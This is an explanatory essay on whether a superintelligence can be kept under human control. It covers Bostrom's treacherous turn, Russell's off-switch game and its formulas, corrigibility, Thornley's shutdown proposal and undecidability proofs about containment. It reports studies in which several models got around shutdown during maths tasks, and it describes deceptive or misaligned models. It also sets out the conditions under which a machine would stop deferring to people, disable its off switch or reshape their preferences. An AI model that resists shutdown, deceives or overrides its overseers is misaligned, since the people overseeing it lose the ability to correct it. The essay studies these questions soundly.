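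It might also require somebody to be in charge of the whole world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage could become one, but so could a dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

A singleton could prevent arms races and other problems that separate powers can't solve. But if it went bad, no healthier country would be left to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. He says people could stay dominant under a singleton if they or their elected representatives chose its goals. If they lost that power, they might never get it back.

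### Has the argument aged well?

Much of the book's urgency comes from the possibility of a sudden takeoff, in which one AI quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else. Besides recursive self-improvement, Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe a route in which computing power becomes very cheap before anyone works out the software for general intelligence, so the first working program could immediately run in huge numbers of copies. Progress since 2014 has mostly been less abrupt. Developers have released many increasingly capable models, and have had to buy enormous numbers of chips to do it.

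A gradual takeoff gives people more chances to correct mistakes. *Superintelligence 13* quotes Kevin Kelly, who expects engineers to simply reprogram any AI whose decisions they dislike. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people trust their neighbours because of shared institutions rather than because they are sure of their neighbours' values. If many AIs joined those institutions, they might keep the peace whatever each AI's values were.

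A defender of Bostrom can reply that a machine that grows slowly could still make a treacherous turn once it became strong enough. Institutions also protect people best when those people have some power of their own, and superintelligences might keep the peace among themselves without extending it to humans. Still, if Hanson is right, the outcome depends less on the character of one machine.

Another criticism is that Bostrom pictures an agent with one fixed goal, while a real AI might have several conflicting aims, or none that lasts. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* noticed that the book implicitly assumes smart things are agents. A system with inconsistent aims would find it harder to keep up a deception for years. But a treacherous turn is still possible without a single goal, if the system's aims conflict with people's and persist until it has enough power to act on them.

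Language models are also very different from a machine with a goal written in code. They are trained on vast amounts of human writing and then rewarded for answers that developers prefer. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* asked whether an AI could read books like Bostrom's, understand what friendliness meant, and then be friendly. Current models can read such books and explain why the sponsor wouldn't want the electrodes, so describing human values to a machine now looks much easier than it did.

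It doesn't show that a model will act on those values. In a 2025 interview with Coda Story, Bostrom points out that a developer may train a model to refuse to help with weapons, but once the model's weights are public, anyone can easily remove this training. A motive that is so easy to remove is weak support for permanent safety. Training on preferred answers also rewards the behaviour that evaluators see, and the possibility of a treacherous turn makes that behaviour unreliable evidence.

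### How Bostrom's views developed

After 2014 Bostrom wrote more about the society that a superintelligence would enter. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) sets out considerations that should carry extra weight in long-term AI policy. With the researcher Carl Shulman, Bostrom also argued that people will need a way of living alongside AIs that may have moral status and political rights. A superintelligence that served humans would not be the ideal outcome if it had rights of its own.

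Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that things have gone well and asks what people would do once machines could do everything better. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he discusses beauty, creativity and honouring one's ancestors, which more urgent concerns now crowd out. People might also adopt arbitrary goals to give their lives structure. He told Coda Story that machines would be better than people at achieving any practical objective, and compared humanity to the children at a fully automated Disneyland, who are still needed to enjoy it. If governing counts as a practical objective, people would have little reason to govern except that they wanted to.

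Bostrom goes further in a draft from the same year, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), which argues that humanity is probably not alone. The universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, people may be living in someone else's simulation, or there may be a god. He calls whatever powers dominate at the largest scale the "cosmic host" and suggests that they may have norms. If so, people would have reason to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and respectful of those norms, and insisting that human norms always take priority might be unwise.

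Bostrom's case is partly prudential, since offending such powers could have consequences, and partly moral. For example, if everyone else in a railway sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger strong enough to shut it may still have reason to leave it open. Bostrom also asks why humans should be better at finding moral truths than beings who know far more.

The proposal would subject a superintelligence to norms that nobody on Earth had chosen. Bostrom admits that people often don't know what these norms require, so they would have to rely on the machine to tell them, as they would with CEV. He also suggests giving an AI goals that are easy to satisfy with limited resources, which would be useful even if there is no host. He notes that human values are fairly easy to satisfy in this way, because people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred.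 An AI with similar preferences would have less reason to risk a fight with people to take everything.

In 2026 Bostrom turned to the timing of superintelligence. He still has a low opinion of human competence. He told Coda Story that in a sense he doesn't trust anybody to guide the transition, although people have to do it as well as they can. He has also complained that people mostly didn't use the years since his book to prepare.

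## Can a more capable machine be designed to defer to people?

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a capable machine any fixed goal, whereas most of Bostrom's methods for shaping a machine's motives try to give it good goals. Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to let people correct it or switch it off, because it could learn about their preferences from their objections. If this worked, people could keep the final say.

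### Machines that don't know what people want

In the usual approach to AI, which Russell calls the "standard model", people choose an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works for chess, where the rules state the whole objective, but it works badly in the real world because people can't list everything they care about. Russell compares the problem to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two. A machine that treats its objective as certain also can't learn anything about that objective from a person who tries to stop it, so it may treat the person as an obstacle.

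Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate Russell's alternative as three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

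Russell counts a great deal as behaviour, including commands, permissions, inaction and the things people make.

An assistance game is a mathematical model of this arrangement. In the simplest version, one person and one robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the things the person might want, and updates it as they interact. Because the person knows the robot is learning, they may try to teach it, and the robot can take this into account.

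Russell lists three basic results about these games. First, under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, people do at least as well on average with the robot as without it. Second, a robot that is uncertain about people's preferences never expects to lose by letting them switch it off, so it will generally defer to them. Third, the robot avoids changing parts of the world whose value to people it doesn't know. Even a robot that knew nothing about human preferences would do things that gave people more options.

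### The off-switch game

The result about switching off comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot is considering an action that has some value *u* to a person. The person knows *u*, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it. The result is worth *u*.
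- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which is worth *u*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the action if *u* is positive and stops it if *u* is negative. Waiting for the person's decision therefore yields *u* or 0, whichever is larger, and the robot values it at E[max(*u*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can expect is max(E[*u*], 0), which it gets by acting if the average of *u* is positive and switching itself off otherwise.

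For every possible *u*, max(*u*, 0) is at least as large as *u* and at least as large as 0. The averages must follow the same order, so

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, the person will block the action in the bad case, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch working, even though the action is probably good.

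This works only because the person's decision depends on *u*. If lightning might switch the robot off instead, the robot would learn nothing from the interruption about whether the action was good. Waiting would then be worth only a fraction of E[*u*], and the robot would do better to decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with a fixed objective is in much the same position when a person reaches for the switch. They quote Russell's remark about such a robot that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

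### Why deference can shrink as the machine learns

The derivation assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one. In the example, waiting is then worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This is more than 4, the value of acting at once, only when *e* is below 1/3.

Now suppose the robot has learned more and is 99% sure the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. The robot defers only if the person's error rate is below about 2%.

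| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Robot defers while the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A person who is wrong 5% of the time would control the robot in the first row but not in the second, even though they are equally reliable in both. If the robot were completely certain, it would defer only to someone who never made a mistake.

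Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

σ² · E[π′(*u*)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(*u*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *u*, and π′(*u*) is how steeply that probability rises with *u*. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is less certain and if the person is good at telling helpful actions from harmful ones. It has less reason if it has a strong opinion and expects the person to overrule it.

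Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Adults might seem similarly unreliable to a superintelligence. It could learn a lot about human preferences from everything people have written and done, which would reduce its uncertainty. It could also see that people often misjudge plans they don't understand, which would raise its estimate of *e*. Both changes would weaken its reason to defer.

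This matters less if the machine's confidence is justified, because a machine that is right 99.9% of the time will seldom do harm by going ahead. But people would then be relying on its judgment, and they would no longer control it in any decision where it was confident.

Designers can't solve this simply by making a machine very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence supports is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn about *u* only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

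### What if the machine is wrong about what it is learning?

In 2015 the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues called a machine that accepts correction "corrigible". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four conditions. A corrigible machine tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops, which would include correcting any new systems it builds.

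Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine that already had a goal defer to people. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Indifference is a fragile basis for control, since a very small advantage to either option would decide what the machine does. *The Veto Variable* treats building a machine that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem in 2026.

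Russell's approach seems to avoid this difficulty, because a machine that is unsure of its goal has a positive reason to accept correction. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this reason can disappear if programmers make a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

In Carey's example, a machine must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the machine counts the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50. A machine with this error ranks the risky action above the safe one whatever the person wants. The person's orders can't change this ranking, because the machine is uncertain only about the person's wishes, not about the faulty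 formula. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so they are better off not using the machine.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine sees no reason to obey it. Carey then tries several repairs:

- Programmers can hard-code the machine to shut down on command. This works if the machine has no way around the switch, and the game is then worth 0.9 to the person. If there is a way around, the faulty machine takes it.
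- They can offer the machine a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and is useless.
- They can give it exactly as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. It then avoids the switch whenever avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

This objection is damaging because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends only on one small component that programmers can check thoroughly. A partial answer to the objection is to have the machine follow orders for a trial period while it checks whether its model of the person predicts those orders. Carey replies that a system protected against only some kinds of error will still be incorrigible when it has other kinds.

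### Hearing people out and then ignoring them

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how a machine could stop deferring to people even without a programming error. In an example taken from Russell, an AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

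Her answer might mislead Rob because of a bad connection, or because she is lying, bargaining or deceiving herself. Engineers can fix the connection, but they can't stop people from misdescribing their own wishes. They could try to build a machine that ignores this possibility, but it would understand people poorly and be bad at many useful tasks.

The off-switch game resembles a theorem by I. J. Good, the statistician who defined the ultraintelligent machine. Good proved that under certain conditions free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Neth points out that this gives a machine a reason to listen to people but not to obey them. In the hotel example, Rob would always be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then ignore her.

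Neth also doubts that an AI will always value information. Some reasonable decision rules give extra weight to the worst case, and a machine that used one might avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Good's theorem also assumes that the decision-maker is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Perfect updating takes too much computation for complicated problems, so a realistic machine couldn't have that certainty.

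One reply is that a machine should not defer when people are probably mistaken. Neth agrees that this looks fine if the machine has a sensible prior. But people would have to give it one, and that may be as hard as writing down the right objective, which Russell wanted to avoid. For example, a machine with a strange prior may be confident about a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. It may go ahead without asking, and nobody could undo the result.

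Thorstad has a more reassuring reply about catastrophes. He argues that a machine that cared at all about people would take an urgent request to shut down seriously, because the request is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen. He compares the machine to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. When the dog picks up something on a walk that it would rather eat, it drops it if Thorstad asks, because it then prefers to do what he asked.

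The worked example supports him to some extent. If the bad outcome is a loss of 500 instead of 20, a robot that is 99% confident defers until the person's error rate reaches about 34%, instead of 2%. High stakes can therefore restore much of the deference that confidence removes, but only if the machine recognises that the stakes are high. Carey's faulty machine counts the disaster as a benefit, so a more urgent warning wouldn't make it defer.

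### When the machine knows things that people don't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, which is an odd assumption to make about a superintelligence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. Russell also co-wrote this paper, and its results are not especially favourable to his proposal.

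In one example, an AI has code for deleting a person's files. The code suits either an old operating system or a new one. The AI knows which kind of code it has, and the person knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

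If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has, and does best by saying yes on the new system and no on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The AI can raise the average to 1.75 by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. Even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing, the best arrangement has the AI bypassing the person half the time.

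Garber and colleagues also prove two more general results. The AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. So a machine would have a reason to consult people only while they knew something relevant that it didn't. People's knowledge of their own wishes would probably remain an advantage the longest, but Russell's machines would spend their time learning about those wishes.

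Garber and colleagues found cases in which an AI defers less often when the person has more information or the AI has less. Limited communication between them can also make the AI defer less often. Full communication is safer because an AI that can tell the person everything it has observed can leave the decision to them. People might struggle to use that option with a superintelligence whose observations would take them centuries to read.

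*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds that an AI may know better than the person how good its proposals are. A person who can't judge the proposals doesn't know when to overrule the AI.

### A machine that doesn't care how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to get deference without uncertainty about goals. *The shutdown problem* (2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. An agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause it if it prefers what happens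 afterward. A useful agent has many preferences about what happens, so it will often prefer one of these outcomes to the other.

Thornley's solution is to design an agent that compares two possible futures only if it would run for the same length of time in both. It prefers collecting five coins in an hour to three coins in an hour, but has no preference between three coins in an hour and five in a day. It therefore has no reason to use up resources disabling the shutdown button so that it can run longer.

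Lacking a preference between two options is different from being indifferent, which means valuing them equally. If the agent were indifferent between a short run with three coins and a long run with either four or five, consistency would make it indifferent between four and five coins in the long run. It would then be useless at collecting coins. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between the short run and either long run, yet still prefer five coins to four in the long run.

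Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent could press a button to make the game longer. They rewarded agents for choosing at random between shorter and longer games, and for collecting as many coins as possible within whichever length they got. The agents became nearly perfect at both.

Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much. In a two-step game where pressing the button adds three steps and extra coins, an ordinary agent presses it. Thornley's agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Yet a good assistant should often want more time to finish something valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. People might accept this loss in a very powerful system in return for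 reliable shutdown, but a company that accepted it would be at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't.

A larger problem is that an agent that doesn't resist being shut down may still do harm before anyone thinks to shut it down. People are likely to think of it late if they don't understand what the agent is doing.

Benavoli and colleagues propose another solution, in which an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over every other task. This meets Thornley's conditions in theory, but they admit that such a priority would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's preferences.

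All these proposals require a superintelligence to accept limits that it could overcome. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), this could happen if the machine truly valued accepting limits, if its design made escape impossible however clever it was, or if it were too weak to escape. Nobody has shown how to design a machine that can't escape, and one too weak to escape would hardly be superintelligent. That leaves a machine that wants to defer, or one that decides to defer because it sees the value of keeping people's trust. In either case people would depend on its motives, as Bostrom concluded.

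### The limits that Russell sees

Russell acknowledges several problems. The first is that what people do is a poor guide to what they want. The loser of a chess game has made a mistake, but a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs an accurate account of how people think.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how to solve assistance games without assuming that the person is perfectly rational. However, the robot must know how likely the person is to choose each action, given how good the person thinks each one is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) holds that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of error. Carey's objection therefore applies here too.

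People's preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two. Worse, a machine could make its job easier by subtly changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, as propaganda sometimes does. An off switch offers little protection against this, since people whose preferences had been changed would see no reason to use it.

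The off-switch game also has only one person, while humanity has billions who want different things. A machine would need a way to compare people's wishes and deal with those who want others to suffer or want to be better off than their neighbours. It would also have to know whose orders count, and engineers can't settle who has legitimate authority over a superintelligence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one.

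Finally, somebody may build a machine without the safeguards. Russell compares this to malicious software, which governments have not managed to stop. He notes that the societies in the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune* ban intelligent machines altogether, and he hopes for a less drastic solution. Even safe machines might enfeeble people by doing too much for them.

### Russell's warnings in 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

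InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the October interview, reports that Russell called perfect alignment unattainable. He said he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run. He compared the usual approach to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and his family.

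Russell has argued for years that machines should remain uncertain about human preferences because nobody can specify them perfectly. But his critics have shown that an uncertain machine also needs a reasonably good starting point, and Russell doesn't explain in his remarks how to provide one.

In the same interview he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development. He would rather have governments certify models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft. Certification could keep some unsafe systems off the market if inspectors had a test that a deceptive model couldn't pass. In November Russell warned of a "significant loss of control" as AI agents gain autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

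### How far today's models are built this way

Developers have adopted part of Russell's idea by building systems that learn about preferences from human behaviour, as his third principle requires. Benavoli and colleagues describe the common method, in which a language model produces pairs of answers and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

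The method largely lacks uncertainty about what people want, because the second model normally gives each answer a single score, which training treats as the thing to maximise. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people are imperfectly rational, a machine will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents that uncertainty. The method also makes people look less rational than they are. Someone choosing between two answers they can't really compare may choose differently on different days, and a machine could treat this as error. In the off-switch game, a machine that attributes more error to people has less reason to defer to them.

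In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described current systems in terms close to Russell's standard model: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

Developers can train deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists practical methods, including training models to accept shutdown and correction, making them defer when unsure, and preventing them from altering the mechanisms people use to oversee them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility may be fairly stable once training has produced it, because small errors would tend to correct themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether training tends to produce machines that scheme to protect their own goals, and left the question open. According to *The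 Veto Variable*, no result yet settles the matter.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

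A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. This suggests that much of the resistance came from confusion about conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive. But Benavoli and colleagues report that most models in Schlatter's study resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown came in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight, so this result casts doubt on whether they have learned whom to obey.

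These tests used older models and a task in which shutdown would have prevented no harm. Thorstad thinks they provide little evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe. *ShutdownMod* (2026) should allow broader tests, since it can turn a record of any agent's work into a test of whether the agent stops when told.

Nobody yet knows whether trained deference will last in situations that training didn't cover. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed in 2023 that if a model is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, most of those goals can favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad finds it implausible that all those goals are equally likely. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, even if its training included no albino snakes. He is probably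 right about situations that resemble training, but nobody could have trained a machine in a situation where it could successfully overrule everyone on Earth.

Christiano, who invented the method of training on human feedback, doesn't think the problem is solved either. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, but people would then have to trust that solution before they had a proven way to make those systems defer.

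## Is permanent control provably impossible?

Bostrom, Russell and Christiano all treat lasting control of a superintelligence as an unsolved problem. Other writers say it has no solution, and some say this has been proved mathematically. No amount of engineering could get around such a proof. The best-known proof is correct, but it rules out something much narrower than control. The broader arguments depend on claims about the world that may be true but are unproven.

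### The proof from the halting problem

The proof comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It builds on Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will stop or run forever. Turing showed that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could use it to write a program called G. When G receives the code of any program, it uses the procedure to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. G then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. If G is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong about G.

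Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can take any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and only then. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
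4. Anyone who wanted to know whether T stops on I could therefore apply Harm to HaltHarm and read off the answer.
5. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so Harm can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program a general-purpose computer can run and can perform at least one harmful action. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. No algorithm can do this in every case, because it would need the procedure Harm.

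A more intelligent checker wouldn't solve this problem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that the laws of physics almost certainly prevent any machine, however intelligent, from computing something that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves a related result about AI that searches programs for flaws. Better training lets it find more flaws in the time available, but if it has to stop searching at some point, it will still miss the flaws in infinitely many unsafe programs. A superintelligence would have the same limitation, and could not reliably tell whether every successor it might build would serve its goals.

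The theorem doesn't prove the claim in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about it, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". It has very little to do with intelligence, since it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day with good reason to feel safe. They doubt that people could have the same practical confidence about a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the question.

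They also suggest that people may be unable to tell when superintelligence has arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to many other properties of programs. Fox replies that the theorem doesn't in general make it impossible to decide whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral. This reply weakens the claim about recognising superintelligence more than it weakens the HaltHarm argument, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

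### Building a system that people can check

The theorem rules out any single test that is right about every program. But people who want to control a superintelligence need the right answer for only one program, or a few, and they can choose which ones to build.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difference with busy beavers. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines of its size that stop. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the five-state case was still open because nobody could show that about 40 machines would run forever. An online group of researchers settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger machines will need new methods.

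A proof can cover infinitely many possible runs of a program without examining each one. Suppose a robot starts at position 0 on a track and moves two places forward or back at random, again and again, while a person stands at position 7. Nobody could establish that the robot will never reach the person just by watching it, but a short proof can. The robot starts at an even number, every move keeps it on an even number, and 7 is odd. Evenness is an invariant, which Kang and Kim describe as a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the harm. Engineers have used such methods to verify real software, including an operating-system kernel.

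Alfonseca and colleagues think these methods are useless for superintelligence. They say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to end poverty or epidemics couldn't work under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgment that the theorem doesn't support. A machine could be allowed to run any calculation and still have an invariant that limits what it does with the results.

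Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend designing AI this way from the start. They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argue that people could build an endless variety of aligned models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. However, operations that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Sending one email is usually harmless, but sending the right million emails could do great harm, so the proof has to cover the whole system as well as its parts. Guaranteeing that a model will stop also doesn't prevent harm it does before then.

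### Tests that can refuse

The proof also requires the controller to let every harmless program run, but a cautious engineer could drop this requirement. In the proof's simple setting, a test could reject any program whose code contains the harmful instruction. It would reject HaltHarm even when T runs forever and HaltHarm is therefore harmless, but it would never let a harmful program through.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what such a gatekeeper can guarantee. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It can allow or refuse the rest. This works well when harm is a single forbidden operation. But a superintelligence could do harm with an ordinary sentence or a subtly wrong medical recommendation, so a test as crude as the one above would have to reject almost everything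 useful.

Pérez-Acle also shows that danger is easier to confirm than safety. If a program opens a safe that it is supposed to leave shut, anyone watching has proof of a violation, although in a catastrophe that proof would come too late. Running for a thousand steps without opening the safe doesn't prove that the program won't open it on the next step. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program searches the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. A gatekeeper that is allowed to refuse programs can reject this one without settling the conjecture.

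The halting theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because they have limited memory and a checker could in principle examine every state they can reach. In practice, there are far too many states to check. A memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly finds that checking a fixed, finite system is possible in principle but intractable in the worst case.

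A time limit doesn't remove the difficulty either. Pérez-Acle imagines a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any verdict that arrives before the time limit is wrong, so a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program for the full time limit. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right about programs of a certain memory size must use roughly that much memory itself. Of the results here, this comes closest to proving that a weaker system can't check a stronger one, but it applies only to checkers that must judge every program of that size correctly. A smaller or faster checker can still be useful if it sometimes abstains.

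*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds that no fixed verifier can certify every case of compliant behaviour above a certain level of complexity. It recommends proof-based verification in response.

All these results concern worst cases, which Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest are rare. That is reassuring about accidents, but less so about a superintelligence trying to get past its checkers, because it could search for programs they would misjudge.

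### What a proof of safety would depend on

Suppose people did build a superintelligence and prove it safe. Kang and Kim list four conditions that would have to hold before anyone could rely on the proof:

- The software that checks the proof must accept only valid proofs. In 2026 an OpenAI agent found flaws in Lean, a widely used proof checker, that let it derive a contradiction. Lean's developers have fixed these flaws, but nobody has certified that the current version has no others.
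- The mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent theory strong enough for this work can prove its own consistency.
- The formal definition of safety must match what people mean by safety.
- The mathematical model must match the machine that people actually switch on.

Mathematicians already accept the risk that their theories are inconsistent, and people can reduce the risk from faulty checkers by using several independent checkers. The other two conditions are harder to meet. If the robot's wheels slip and it moves one place instead of two, the proof about even numbers is still valid, but the robot can now hit the person. For a superintelligence, the model would have to include the machine's effects on people who might believe it, copy it or fight over it.

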